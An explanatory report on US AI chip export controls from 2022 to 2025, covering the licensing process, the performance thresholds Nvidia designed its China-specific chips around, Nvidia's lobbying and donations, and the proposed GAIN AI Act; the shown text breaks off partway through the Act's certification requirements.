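# Commercial and national-security motives in US AI chip export policy, 2022 to 2025

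## How US chip export controls work, and how motives can be inferred

US export controls on AI chips require companies to get the government's permission before selling the most powerful AI processors to certain countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced them against China in October 2022 and gave mainly military reasons. In 2025, the Trump administration dropped a worldwide licensing rule that the Biden administration had issued in its last days, approved large sales to Gulf states, and reopened sales to China in return for a share of the revenue. Critics and defenders disagree about whether those decisions served national security or mainly commercial interests. The question is hard to settle, partly because the law mixes the two aims and partly because the government keeps its files on individual licenses secret.

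### The chips and the license

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed for video games. Developers need them to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers using enormous amounts of data, and to run the finished model for users. Large models require thousands of chips working together, so the speed of the memory and of the links between chips matters as well as arithmetic speed. The same hardware can train a chatbot, simulate a missile or sort surveillance footage. US law calls goods with both civilian and military applications "dual-use".

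The controls center on chips that two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design and factories in Taiwan make. Nvidia's chips can therefore reach Chinese buyers without passing through the United States. BIS regulates such sales through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to chips that foreign firms make with American technology, software or equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). China's best-known domestic alternative is Huawei's Ascend series.

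An export license is government permission to send a controlled item to a given buyer or country. Whether a seller needs one depends on the item, the destination and sometimes the buyer, since BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies it considers a risk. How restrictive a license requirement is depends largely on the review standard. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless there is a strong reason to grant it, and some lawyers regard that as "effectively barring" the export, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Under case-by-case review, officials may decide either way. Officials can loosen the policy by raising the performance threshold at which a chip needs a license, which takes the weaker chips off the control list. They can also leave the list as it is and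 change the review standard or approve an application.

### The Export Control Reform Act of 2018

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act, which became law in August 2018 as part of the annual defense bill. Under the Act's statement of policy, in the United States Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019), the government is to use export controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy", and only as far as necessary to restrict exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential and harm US security, or to further US foreign policy. The purposes of the controls are therefore security and foreign policy, and officials must weigh economic damage before they act.

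Further down, the law links security and commercial aims. Its listed purposes include keeping items out of weapons programs and terrorism, preserving American military superiority and protecting human rights. But Congress also declared that national security requires leadership in science, engineering and manufacturing, and that such leadership "requires that United States persons are competitive in global markets". Officials must keep evaluating how the controls affect that competitiveness. Congress also acknowledged that controls the United States applies alone tend to work less well when buyers can easily get the item elsewhere.

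A commerce secretary can therefore cite the Act's policy statement to justify approving a chip sale to keep Nvidia ahead of Huawei. There is much less legal support for approving a sale to raise money, since the policy statement doesn't mention government revenue and the Act forbids fees on license applications. Support for approving a sale in return for trade concessions is somewhere in between, because carrying out foreign policy is a listed purpose and a trade deal is arguably foreign policy.

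This structure gives every official a reason to cite security, whatever the real reason for a decision, so the stated reason is rather weak evidence on its own. Outsiders also have few ways to test it, because Congress exempted most action under the Act from the ordinary federal procedures for public comment and court review. However, the President must notify two congressional committees before the executive branch amends the export regulations, and must explain the "intent and rationale" of the change.

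### From application to decision

Suppose a chip company wants to ship to a cloud provider in China. It files an application with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that describes the item, the parties and the intended use. BIS registers the application, which starts the time limit for processing it. The steps below come from *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the part of BIS's export regulations that governs licensing.

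| Stage | What happens | Time limit in days |
|---|---|---|
| Initial processing | BIS approves, signals that it intends to deny, returns the application, or refers it to other departments | 9 |
| Agency review | The departments of Defense, Energy and State each recommend approval or denial | 30 |
| Operating Committee | If the departments disagree, the committee's chair decides | 14, then 5 to appeal |
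| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11, then 5 to appeal |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote, with the Secretary of Commerce in the chair | 11, then 5 to appeal |
| President | Final decision | none |

The limits add up to 90 days, the maximum that the regulations allow before a decision or a referral to the President. The count often pauses, for instance while BIS checks a buyer's identity or waits for assurances from a foreign government. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reported in April 2026 that BIS handled nearly 38,000 applications in fiscal 2023, took 38 days on average and approved 85% of them. Those were the latest annual figures it could cite, because BIS had not published its reports for 2024 or 2025. Early in the second Trump administration, BIS had also suspended all license processing for months.

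The procedure favors Commerce, which affects what can be inferred from it about motives. A department that misses the 30-day limit is treated as having no objection, and one that wants a denial must cite a legal basis. The Operating Committee usually doesn't vote, and its chair, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints, decides alone. A Senate-confirmed official must sign a department's appeal to the Advisory Committee, and the head of the department must sign any further appeal to the Review Board. An objection that rose two or three levels is therefore strong evidence that someone in the security agencies thought the sale dangerous, but the absence of an objection is only weak evidence that nobody did.

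The departments' stakes also differ. BIS placed the 2022 chip controls under the legal heading of "regional stability", which the regulations list as a main concern of Defense and State but not of Energy.

Officials at the reviewing departments told Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), that BIS had sometimes removed license conditions after everyone had agreed on them, without consulting anyone. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), BIS responded that the conditions were redundant or inconsistent with standard terms. GAO also found that the other departments lacked ready access to all the relevant information on an application. BIS accepted the recommendations to fix both problems.

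The Commerce Department can also bypass the interagency process. BIS can impose a license requirement on a single company through an "is-informed" letter, and a House bill, the *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act*, would put the resulting licenses through the same interagency process as any other. In June 2026 the department briefly imposed export controls on two of the AI company Anthropic's models without interagency review. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that no such review was required, S&P Global (2026) reported. Who should run the disputes is also contested. Project 2025, a conservative plan for the second Trump administration, proposed giving the undersecretary who heads BIS "lead authority" over them in place of a lower-ranking assistant secretary, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors,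 BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025).

Almost none of this reaches the public, because the Act shields applications, licenses and the reasoning behind them from disclosure unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that release would serve the national interest. BIS must give a rejected applicant the legal basis and, where security permits, the specific considerations. But a former chair of the Operating Committee wrote in an article for the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims that companies learn the result of a dispute without learning which concerns each agency raised. The chair or senior minority member of a responsible congressional committee may demand the files, though the committee needs a formal finding before it can disclose confidential material. Outsiders therefore learn about motives in particular cases largely from leaks, congressional releases and officials' remarks. Leaks deserve some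 caution, because the people who lost an argument inside the government have the most reason to talk about it.

### What officials said in 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) initially gave military and humanitarian reasons for the controls. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), its October 7 announcement, argued that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to build weapons, speed up military planning and logistics, and monitor its own citizens. Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, described the goal as keeping sensitive technology from China's military, intelligence and security services.

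The rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), goes into more detail, citing nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, electronic warfare, radar, and signals intelligence. It also explains why BIS did not simply bar sales to the Chinese army. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, China works to remove the barriers between its civilian and defense industries, so a seller often cannot tell where an item will end up. BIS made that point about American help for Chinese chip factories, but the same reasoning applies to the chips. BIS therefore required a license for all of China and reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial.

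Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had set out a larger ambition. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors on a "sliding scale", but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. He also called export controls a potential "strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries, citing the restrictions on Russia.

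These are different standards, and much of the later argument depends on which one a person has in mind. A policy meant to deny China particular military uses can allow the sale of chips too weak for those uses. If the aim is the largest possible lead, however, any sale that helps Chinese developers catch up undermines it, even when the buyer makes shopping software. The second standard is also much closer to economic rivalry, and Sullivan did not hide this. In the speech, he treated technological advantage as both a domestic and a security matter, and he presented export controls alongside $52 billion in federal support for chip manufacturing and research at home.

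### Security, safety and commerce

Neither the October announcement nor Sullivan's speech mentions the danger that very capable AI might cause harm no matter who owns it. That concern entered the debate later and is worth considering separately from the others.

The security rationale for controls is that a rival state could use the chips to cause military, intelligence or strategic harm. The safety rationale is that keeping the most capable AI in few, well-secured hands limits misuse, theft of models and loss of control. The two often support the same rule, but they can differ over cases such as a data center in a friendly country that has a friendly owner and poor protection against hackers. This is a serious problem under the safety rationale, because anyone who steals the trained model can use it. Under the security rationale, it matters mostly if the thief or the eventual user of the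 chips is a rival state, and a well-guarded laboratory belonging to a Chinese state company would be a far greater concern.

By that measure, the latest rule is still mostly about security. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued in November, restricts chip exports to overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. The stated aim is to keep those companies from training advanced models on American chips. Whether a customer is covered depends on where it has its headquarters. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt because the bureau sees no comparable threat from them.

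A commercial motive is the wish to gain sales, investment, government revenue or trade concessions. Different people want different things from this list. Nvidia wants sales, while a trade negotiator may want a tariff settlement and not care about Nvidia's sales at all. When a company lobbied for a decision, a department drafted it and a president approved it, attributing a single motive to the decision is a simplification.

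The larger difficulty is that either motive can support either restricting or selling chips. The Congressional Research Service sets out an argument for selling that is, at least in form, about security. It holds that sales make American firms more competitive and may keep Chinese buyers dependent on them, while controls could push China to build its own industry faster. China was already pursuing self-reliance in chips, which weakens that last point somewhat. Restriction can also serve commercial interests. An American AI developer gains if its Chinese competitors cannot get good hardware, and it can truthfully cite security when asking for tighter controls. A single control may also serve both motives equally well, since one that slows China's military computing also slows the Chinese companies that compete with American ones.

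### Five tests of motive

Given all this, the useful evidence is whatever would look different if the motive were different. If an official who cared only about security and an official who cared only about revenue would both have signed the same license, the signature reveals nothing. Five questions help find the places where they would part:

1. Does the design of the control fit the risk that officials cite for it?
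2. Do the conditions attached to a sale reduce that risk?
3. Which agencies objected?
4. What else was happening when the decision came?
5. Did the government exchange the control for something unrelated to it?

When US officials wrote the 2022 rule, they feared that China's military would use American chips. They believed they could not tell military buyers from civilian ones, so they restricted sales to the whole country, even though American companies would lose revenue. Accepting that loss is fairly good evidence that the government, at least, had a security motive.

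The conditions attached to a sale often reveal more about motive than the decision to allow it. When the administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip in China, it required a laboratory in the United States to test each shipment first. Checking that the chips stay within the permitted performance has an obvious security use. But the chips come from Taiwan, so testing them in the United States means importing them, which triggers a 25% tariff from which most chips for American use are exempt. Lawyers at the Congressional Research Service observe that these exemptions may support the view that the tariff is a fee for export permission. Against that view, they note that the tariff could still fall on some chips that stay in the country, and that a company could avoid it by manufacturing in the United States. The motive remains open to argument, but security alone does not readily explain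 why the laboratory must be in the United States.

The security agencies' objections deserve weight because these agencies see intelligence that outsiders do not. Robbins, Schmitz and Larson (2026), in *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips*, reported that in November 2026 the Commerce Department came under scrutiny for clearing Chinese companies to handle Nvidia chips despite concerns from cabinet officials and intelligence agencies. Such an override shows that Commerce either weighed the risk differently or gave more weight to something else, but not what that something else was. Defense and intelligence officials also have their own habits, and an agency that bears none of the cost of lost sales has less reason to hold back an objection.

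Timing is the weakest of the five. BIS reportedly held back export control actions against China during tariff talks in 2025. This suggests a connection, but governments do many things in the same month, so the overlap is weak evidence without support from documents or witnesses.

It is harder to explain a control on security grounds when the government trades it for something else. In 2025 BIS told the makers of chip-design software that they needed licenses to sell in China. In July it withdrew the requirement after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American firms. The Congressional Research Service, which recounts the episode, notes that some former officials objected to this kind of bargaining because earlier administrations had refused when China tried to negotiate over security controls. The magnets did not change whatever security risk the software posed.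 The exchange shows that officials valued the magnets more than the control, but it does not prove a commercial motive. American manufacturers needed the magnets, and a government could reasonably treat losing the supply of an industrial input as a security problem.

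## How performance thresholds were set, and how Nvidia designed chips to fit them

The chip thresholds are the easiest controls to check against the risks officials cite for them, because BIS published the limits and Nvidia publishes its chips' performance. BIS set limits for China in October 2022 and rewrote them in October 2023. Both times, Nvidia soon had chips for Chinese customers that fell just outside the restrictions.

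### The 2022 limits and the A800

The October 2022 rule required a license to export a chip to China if the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score was the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers processed. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and multiplying by the length offsets that advantage. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's example, 600 trillion operations at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800.

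Nvidia's main data-center chip at the time, the A100, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a performance score of 4,992 (312 × 16). Its links to other chips run at 600 gigabytes per second. The A100 exceeded the performance limit by 4% and met the link-speed limit exactly, which suggests that BIS based both limits on this chip.

Nvidia responded with the A800, the same processor with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. Its score was still 4,992, but it no longer needed a license because the rule covered only chips that reached both limits. Chiao (2023), in *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*, mistakenly says a chip for China had to stay below both limits, when staying below one was enough. Euronews (2022) quoted Nvidia as saying that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". The second point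 mattered because the rule also covered chips that buyers could reprogram to reach the higher speed.

The rule therefore put no ceiling on the processing power of a chip with slow links. This mattered much more with Nvidia's next generation of chips. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a score of 15,832, more than three times the limit. Nvidia's data sheet lists twice as many operations, but that figure assumes a shortcut called sparsity, which BIS told companies to leave out. The H800, the version for China, matched the H100's speed for AI work but had slower links.

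Setting a threshold for link speed made sense because chips that train a large model together constantly exchange results, and slow links leave them waiting. Supercomputer simulations have the same problem. But cutting the speed by a third did not slow training enough. A year later, BIS wrote that it had learned some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable" training capability.

Before publishing the rule, the government told Nvidia in August 2022 that the A100 and H100 would need licenses. The A800 went into production in the third quarter. According to Fortune (2023), about $400 million in quarterly sales was at stake. Neither Nvidia nor the Commerce Department would tell Reuters whether they had discussed the new chip.

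### The 2023 limits

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security removed the link-speed test from the control. (It told one commenter that it was keeping the test, but the new control text has none.) Total processing performance (TPP) replaced the old score with a more precise definition. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-then-add steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions. The 2 in the formula counts each step as two operations. Chipmakers' data sheets already count this way, so a reader can usually get the result by multiplying the advertised figure by the bit length. If the result differs between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

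BIS also added a limit on performance density, which is TPP per square millimeter of the silicon that does the processing. Without this limit, a buyer could have replaced one restricted chip with several smaller ones that had the same combined performance. The table gives the limits for data-center chips going to China.

| TPP | Performance density | What the seller had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | Get a license, with a presumption of denial |
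| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Get a license, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Notify BIS and wait up to 25 days for an objection |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notify BIS and wait up to 25 days for an objection |

The A800 and H800 now needed licenses because their TPP was above 4,800. BIS also extended the requirement to many other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, and to Chinese-headquartered companies buying elsewhere, after reports that Chinese firms were using foreign subsidiaries to get chips. Most chips designed for gaming with a TPP below 4,800 remained uncontrolled.

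The rule was due to take effect after 30 days. But on October 23, less than a week after the announcement, the government told Nvidia that the requirements applied immediately to its main data-center chips, according to Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2025. Nvidia lost a final month of sales. The change also stopped Chinese buyers from stocking up, which is fairly good evidence that officials were serious about closing the gap.

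### The H20, worked through

Within weeks, Nvidia had samples of a new chip for China, the H20. It performs 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 148 trillion at 16 bits. Either figure gives the same TPP:

296 × 8 = 148 × 16 = 2,368

That is 32 points, or 1.3%, below the 2,400 at which the notification requirement began for chips of its density.

According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024), the H20 uses the same piece of silicon, or die, as the H100. EvoKernel's *NVIDIA H200 SXM 141GB*, a specification page for another chip of the same generation, gives its area as 814 square millimeters. The density is therefore:

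2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.91

This is 9% below 3.2, the lowest density at which a chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 required notification. The H100's density is 19.4.

The H20 had to stay below both limits. If its TPP had been slightly higher, its density of 2.91 would have put it in the third row of the table, and if its density had reached 3.2, its TPP would have put it in the fourth. Nvidia kept the density down by using a very large die and switching off many of its processing cores, leaving 41% fewer than in the top H100, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. The idle cores still counted toward the die's area. On any die smaller than 740 square millimeters, the same TPP would have exceeded the density limit, which was meant to stop buyers from combining small, efficient chips.

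The H20 therefore needed neither a license nor a notification.

### Why memory speed mattered

The H20 was much weaker than the H100 only in the respect that BIS measured:

| | A100 | A800 | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing score or TPP | 4,992 | 4,992 | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Link speed (gigabytes per second) | 600 | 400 | 900 | 900 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | up to 2.0 | up to 2.0 | 3.35 | 4.0 |
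| License needed for China under the 2022 limits | yes | no | yes | no |
| License needed for China under the 2023 limits | yes | yes | yes | no |

Since the export thresholds no longer covered link speed, Nvidia could restore it to 900 gigabytes per second on the H20, as Guru3D reported. The thresholds had never covered memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read stored data, and the H20's is 19% higher than the H100's.

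Memory speed matters most when a developer runs a finished model. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip typically has to read all the model's internal numbers from memory. A model with 70 billion of these numbers, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read that in about 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 in about 21. The calculations for each token, roughly two operations per number, take the H20 less than half a millisecond. Reading memory therefore takes up nearly all of the H20's time, and because it reads faster than the H100, it is the faster chip for a single user.

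When a chip serves many users at once, it can read the model once for all of them, so calculation speed matters more. By the same arithmetic, the H20 loses its advantage at about 44 simultaneous requests, though each conversation also adds data for the chip to read, which favors the H20. In training, a chip processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the model, so calculation speed is the limit and the H100 is up to 6.7 times as fast.

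Outside analysts Patel, Nishball and Xie had thought the revised rule closed every conceivable loophole, but in November 2023 they reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that the new chip was more than 20% faster than the H100 at running language models, close to the gain expected from the bandwidth figures alone.

The 2023 limits therefore addressed BIS's worry about China training advanced models much better than its worry about military use. TPP is a reasonable measure of a chip's value for training, but the military uses BIS listed, such as target recognition and battlefield decision-making, involve running models that have already been trained. A weapon in the field wouldn't carry a data-center chip, but a command center could well use thousands of them. In April 2025 the Trump administration imposed a license requirement that took memory and link speed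 into account.

### What a threshold is worth to a seller

For a chip company, a published threshold works as a product specification. The company doesn't need a license to sell a chip below the threshold, so the other government departments have no individual sale to review and nobody can attach conditions. The company's engineers therefore have a strong reason to get as close to the limit as they can and to improve whatever the government doesn't measure. This is ordinary compliance, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, openly described the plan in December 2023 as working with the government on "a new set of products that comply".

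The Chinese market was large enough to justify designing chips for it. A Reuters report in Cyprus Mail (2023) put China's AI chip market at $7 billion and Nvidia's share at more than 90%. The new limits hurt Nvidia's business there at first. China had provided as much as a quarter of the company's data-center revenue, but in February 2024 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the share had fallen to a mid-single-digit percentage (Fortune, 2024).

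According to Nvidia's *Segment Information*, revenue from customers headquartered in China rose from $12.3 billion (about 20% of total revenue) in the fiscal year that ended in January 2024 to $25.0 billion (19%) in the next, the H20's first year on sale. The following year, after the new license requirement for the H20, it fell to $19.7 billion (9%). These figures cover all of Nvidia's products and include chips that Chinese companies used abroad, so H20 sales explain only part of the rise. Still, the doubling suggests that the earlier export rules did not shut Nvidia out of China.

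### What industry asked for

The 2022 rule drew 43 public comments. Companies and trade groups argued that it was too complex and that small firms would stop legal exports out of caution. They also warned that controls applied by the United States alone would leave a gap for foreign competitors, and said that American firms fund research partly with revenue from China. One commenter argued that China's military relies mainly on older chips made at home. A member of Congress forwarded a constituent's complaint that the rule would damage American industry.

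BIS conceded more on form than on substance. It simplified the calculations, narrowed some provisions and excluded many consumer chips. It worked closely with an advisory committee, drawn largely from industry, on the note that defines TPP. But it controlled more data-center chips than before. It responded to the argument about older chips by saying that the most advanced weapons and the supercomputers used to design them do need advanced chips. It admitted that Chinese suppliers might fill the gap, and asked for information about what they could make.

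That is roughly what one would expect from an agency with a security aim and a legal duty to consider the economic cost. The comments don't show who proposed the figure of 2,400, or whether anyone on the committee pointed out that memory speed was missing.

### Oversight or deliberate opening?

On December 2, 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo publicly warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip "around a particular cut line" in a way that let China do AI, she would control it "the very next day". Martin (2023), in *‘We cannot let China get these chips’*, reported that Raimondo singled out Nvidia and told chip executives that national security mattered more than short-term revenue. By then Nvidia had designed the H20 and two weaker chips for China.

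Nine days later, Raimondo told Reuters that Nvidia "can, will and should" sell AI chips to China, because most of them would have commercial uses. The US would withhold the most powerful chips, which would let China train frontier models, the most capable of the day. The same day, she said the department looked at "every spec of every new chip", according to Caixin's *U.S. Is Looking Into AI Chips Nvidia Makes for China, Raimondo Says* (2023).

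In 2022, officials probably left this market open by mistake, because they failed to foresee what Nvidia would do. BIS described the later changes as a way to prevent "technical workarounds", and it had little reason to close the gap within a year, and then cancel the grace period, if it had wanted Nvidia to keep selling A800s. BIS had consulted its technical committees, and any engineer could see that a company could avoid a test requiring two conditions by slowing the links, but officials may still not have known how little this would hurt training.

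The Biden administration may not have foreseen the H20, but after November 2023 it knowingly let sales go ahead. The chip's specifications were public, and Raimondo said the department was checking them. The administration left office thirteen months later without restricting the chip. Officials probably found the chip acceptable because it was poor at training, which fits what Raimondo told Reuters.

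That choice doesn't prove a commercial motive, since the law requires officials to weigh economic harm and Raimondo had a consistent account of the danger. Her claim about commercial uses is weaker. If the difficulty of telling civilian buyers from military ones justified controlling the H100 throughout China, it applied to the H20 too. Selling the H20 was then safe only if it was too weak to matter in military hands, and it wasn't weak at running models.

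### The Chinese view: economic containment

The Chinese government has rejected the security explanation from the start. After the October 2022 rule, its foreign ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to hold back Chinese companies and preserve its own technological dominance. In December 2022, China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization. A year later, *AI chip sale talk proves China's heft for MNCs* (Cheng, Ma and Heng, 2023), an article in the state-run *China Daily* about the talks with Nvidia, cited industry experts who called the controls politically motivated and expected them to cause multinational companies huge losses.

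This view has some merit. It fits Jake Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead in advanced chips, and Raimondo's remark about frontier models did not exempt models with no military purpose.

BIS replied to critics in 2023 that the chip controls were not "protective trade measures". Such measures usually shield domestic producers from foreign competition, but the controls reduced Nvidia's sales and gave its Chinese rivals an opportunity. American AI developers stood to gain from weaker Chinese competitors, however, so the lost sales do not rule out an economic aim. The H20 is stronger evidence against broad containment, because a government trying to hold back China's whole digital economy would have had little reason to allow sales of a chip that could run commercial chatbots faster than the H100.

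## Nvidia's lobbying and the companies on the other side

Nvidia barely had a lobbying operation when it designed the A800 and the H20. It had no federal lobbyists in mid-2022, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), and in all of 2024 it spent less on lobbying than Meta did in ten days. By late 2025, Jensen Huang was discussing export controls with the president in person. By then, some of Nvidia's largest customers had begun to support tighter controls, partly for their own commercial reasons.

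### Spending

Nvidia spent $6.19 million on federal lobbying from its return to lobbying in December 2022 to the end of 2025, including $4.95 million in 2025, according to *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*. Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, calculated the total from the quarterly spending reports that companies must file. The table compares each year's spending with Nvidia's revenue from customers headquartered in China.

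| Year | Lobbying | Revenue from China | Lobbying per $1 million of that revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $0.6 million | $12.3 billion | about $49 |
| 2024 | $0.64 million | $25.0 billion | about $26 |
| 2025 | $4.95 million | $19.7 billion | about $251 |

The 2023 lobbying figure includes December 2022, and the revenue years end in the following January.

Even Nvidia's 2025 total was small by industry standards. Microsoft spent $10.1 million on lobbying that year. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Amazon spent $17.9 million. Together the two companies spent more than five times as much as Nvidia, but they also lobby on antitrust, privacy, taxes and many other issues, so their totals are a poor guide to how much they spent lobbying on chips.

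Lobbying spending on both sides rose in the third quarter of 2025, when the Senate took up a bill to restrict Nvidia's sales. Nvidia's spending tripled to $1.9 million, AMD's rose to $1.5 million, and Anthropic's reached $1 million for the first time, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Anthropic has since overtaken Nvidia, spending $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026 compared with Nvidia's $1.25 million.

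These amounts are tiny compared with the sales at stake. By one press estimate, Chinese companies bought $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025, and Huang put the value of the Chinese market at about $50 billion. If lobbying budgets decided export policy, Nvidia would have had good reason to spend far more. But the budget excludes donations and investment pledges, and Huang did much of the important lobbying himself.

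### How Nvidia reached the president

Nvidia's formal lobbying was fairly ordinary. Its filing for the first quarter of 2025 lists export controls and amendments to the export regulations, according to Quiver Quantitative, and its fourth-quarter filing adds the annual defense bill. The company had relied on small lobbying firms until it hired BGR Government Affairs, which assigned it five lobbyists, Legis1 reported. Nvidia was blunter in public, attacking the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 while crediting the first Trump administration with laying the foundation for America's success in AI.

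In April 2025, Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, that cost $1 million a head. The administration had spent months preparing controls on the H20 and was ready to issue them as early as the following week. *Trump administration backs off Nvidia’s ‘H20’ chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (Feng and Allyn, 2025) reported, citing two people who knew of the plan, that the White House put the controls on hold after the dinner. One of the two people said the change came after Nvidia promised to invest in American AI data centers. It is unclear whether Huang spoke to Trump that evening. The administration still imposed the license requirement later that month.

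Huang then began a much larger campaign. He traveled with Trump, testified before Congress and courted allies in the White House, according to a New York Times account summarized in OODA Loop's *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang Persuaded Trump to Sell A.I. Chips to China*. Business Standard's *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump* recounts that Trump, who had once wanted to break up Nvidia, praised Huang several times in a speech Huang attended. In July Huang met Trump again and, according to an Nvidia post, reaffirmed the company's support for the administration's efforts to create jobs and bring manufacturing home. The post also announced that H20 sales to China would resume.

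Nvidia's lobbying included promises of investment. TBPN Digest's *Jensen Huang's behind-the-scenes White House deal unlocked H20 chip sales to China* (2025) puts the offer at $500 billion, but this is a secondhand summary, and big investment announcements often include spending a company had already planned.

Huang's best-known ally was David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and crypto. Sacks wanted to ask of any proposed control, "What maximizes our global market share?", according to CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, a commentary by the trade lawyer Thomas Howell. Market share is a commercial measure, but Sacks treated it as a strategic goal and worried about developing countries running on Huawei's hardware. Issue One points out that Sacks and his investment firm kept more than 400 stakes in AI-related companies. It is hard to say how those stakes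 would affect his position on chip exports, because many AI companies buy computing power and would gain if fewer chips went to China.

On December 1, 2026, Huang testified under oath to two House committees and named Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as his two main contacts in the administration. Huang said of Trump, "Whenever he calls I'm at his service" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony*). The contact with Lutnick may matter as much, since the Commerce Department controls most stages of licensing. The testimony reveals less about what the men said to each other. Huang could not recall whether he had deleted text messages with either of them. The count in *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (Ruwitch, 2026) covers the whole interview.

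### The ballroom donation

In October 2025, someone from the White House contacted Nvidia about donating to the ballroom Trump was building on the site of the East Wing. Huang testified that the caller described what other donors had done and that Nvidia's board chose $25 million, the top tier, according to Novaknown's *Nvidia Paid $25M for Trump's Ballroom* (2026). He told the committees that it "didn't occur to me to say that it wasn't appropriate". NBC News, relying on one unnamed source, identified the caller as Meredith O'Rourke, a Trump fundraiser who works outside the government.

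Nvidia gave $25 million to Trump's ballroom project, five times what it spent on lobbying that year. The company asked for anonymity, and the White House left it off the public list of donors. Huang told reporters in 2025 that he was "delighted to be part of it" (Reuters, *Nvidia's Huang joins tech titans funding Trump's ballroom*, 2025), but the amount became public only a year later, when The Washington Post obtained a confidential list. Apple gave the same amount, according to Stanciuc (*Nvidia and Apple each gave $25M to Trump's ballroom, Washington Post says*, 2026).

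Finkle (2025), Nvidia's vice president for external affairs, wrote to Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, that the gift was "a purely charitable contribution" to the trust that looks after the National Mall. Finkle did not mention the amount or the call from the White House.

Huang testified that there was "no relationship" between Nvidia's gift to the ballroom and Trump's decision on chip sales. The case against that denial rests mainly on the dates. On October 31, Huang said it was up to Trump whether Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips in China, and on December 8 Trump approved sales of the H200 there. The list of donors weakens that case. The Post's list has 67 donations worth $333 million, many from companies with no interest in chip exports. The fundraisers also approached Amazon and Microsoft, which both lost that autumn's chip fight to Nvidia. Amazon had been discussing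 amounts with them since August and gave money. A fundraiser contacted Microsoft, according to Sen. Elizabeth Warren's office (2026).

The request reflects more on the government than on Nvidia, because a company waiting for the president to decide on a market worth billions can't easily refuse a call from the White House. Officials who cared about keeping security decisions free of suspicion would not have called Nvidia until the decision was made.

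### What the GAIN AI Act would have required

The dispute over chip exports that autumn was about the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act. Warren and Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, proposed it on September 2, 2025, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. It was mainly meant to give American customers priority over Chinese customers for advanced AI chips.

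Suppose Nvidia wanted to sell 10,000 H20s to a Chinese cloud provider. Under the version introduced on November 6, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), it would have to offer the chips publicly and give American buyers at least 15 business days to ask for them. Any American buyer who wanted some or all of the chips would come first, as long as they took real steps to complete the purchase within another 15 business days. Nvidia would then have to certify three things to BIS:

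- It had no backlog of American orders.
- It could not reasonably foresee that the sale would cause one, or reduce production capacity for American buyers, in the next 12 months.
- It was not giving foreign buyers better prices or terms.

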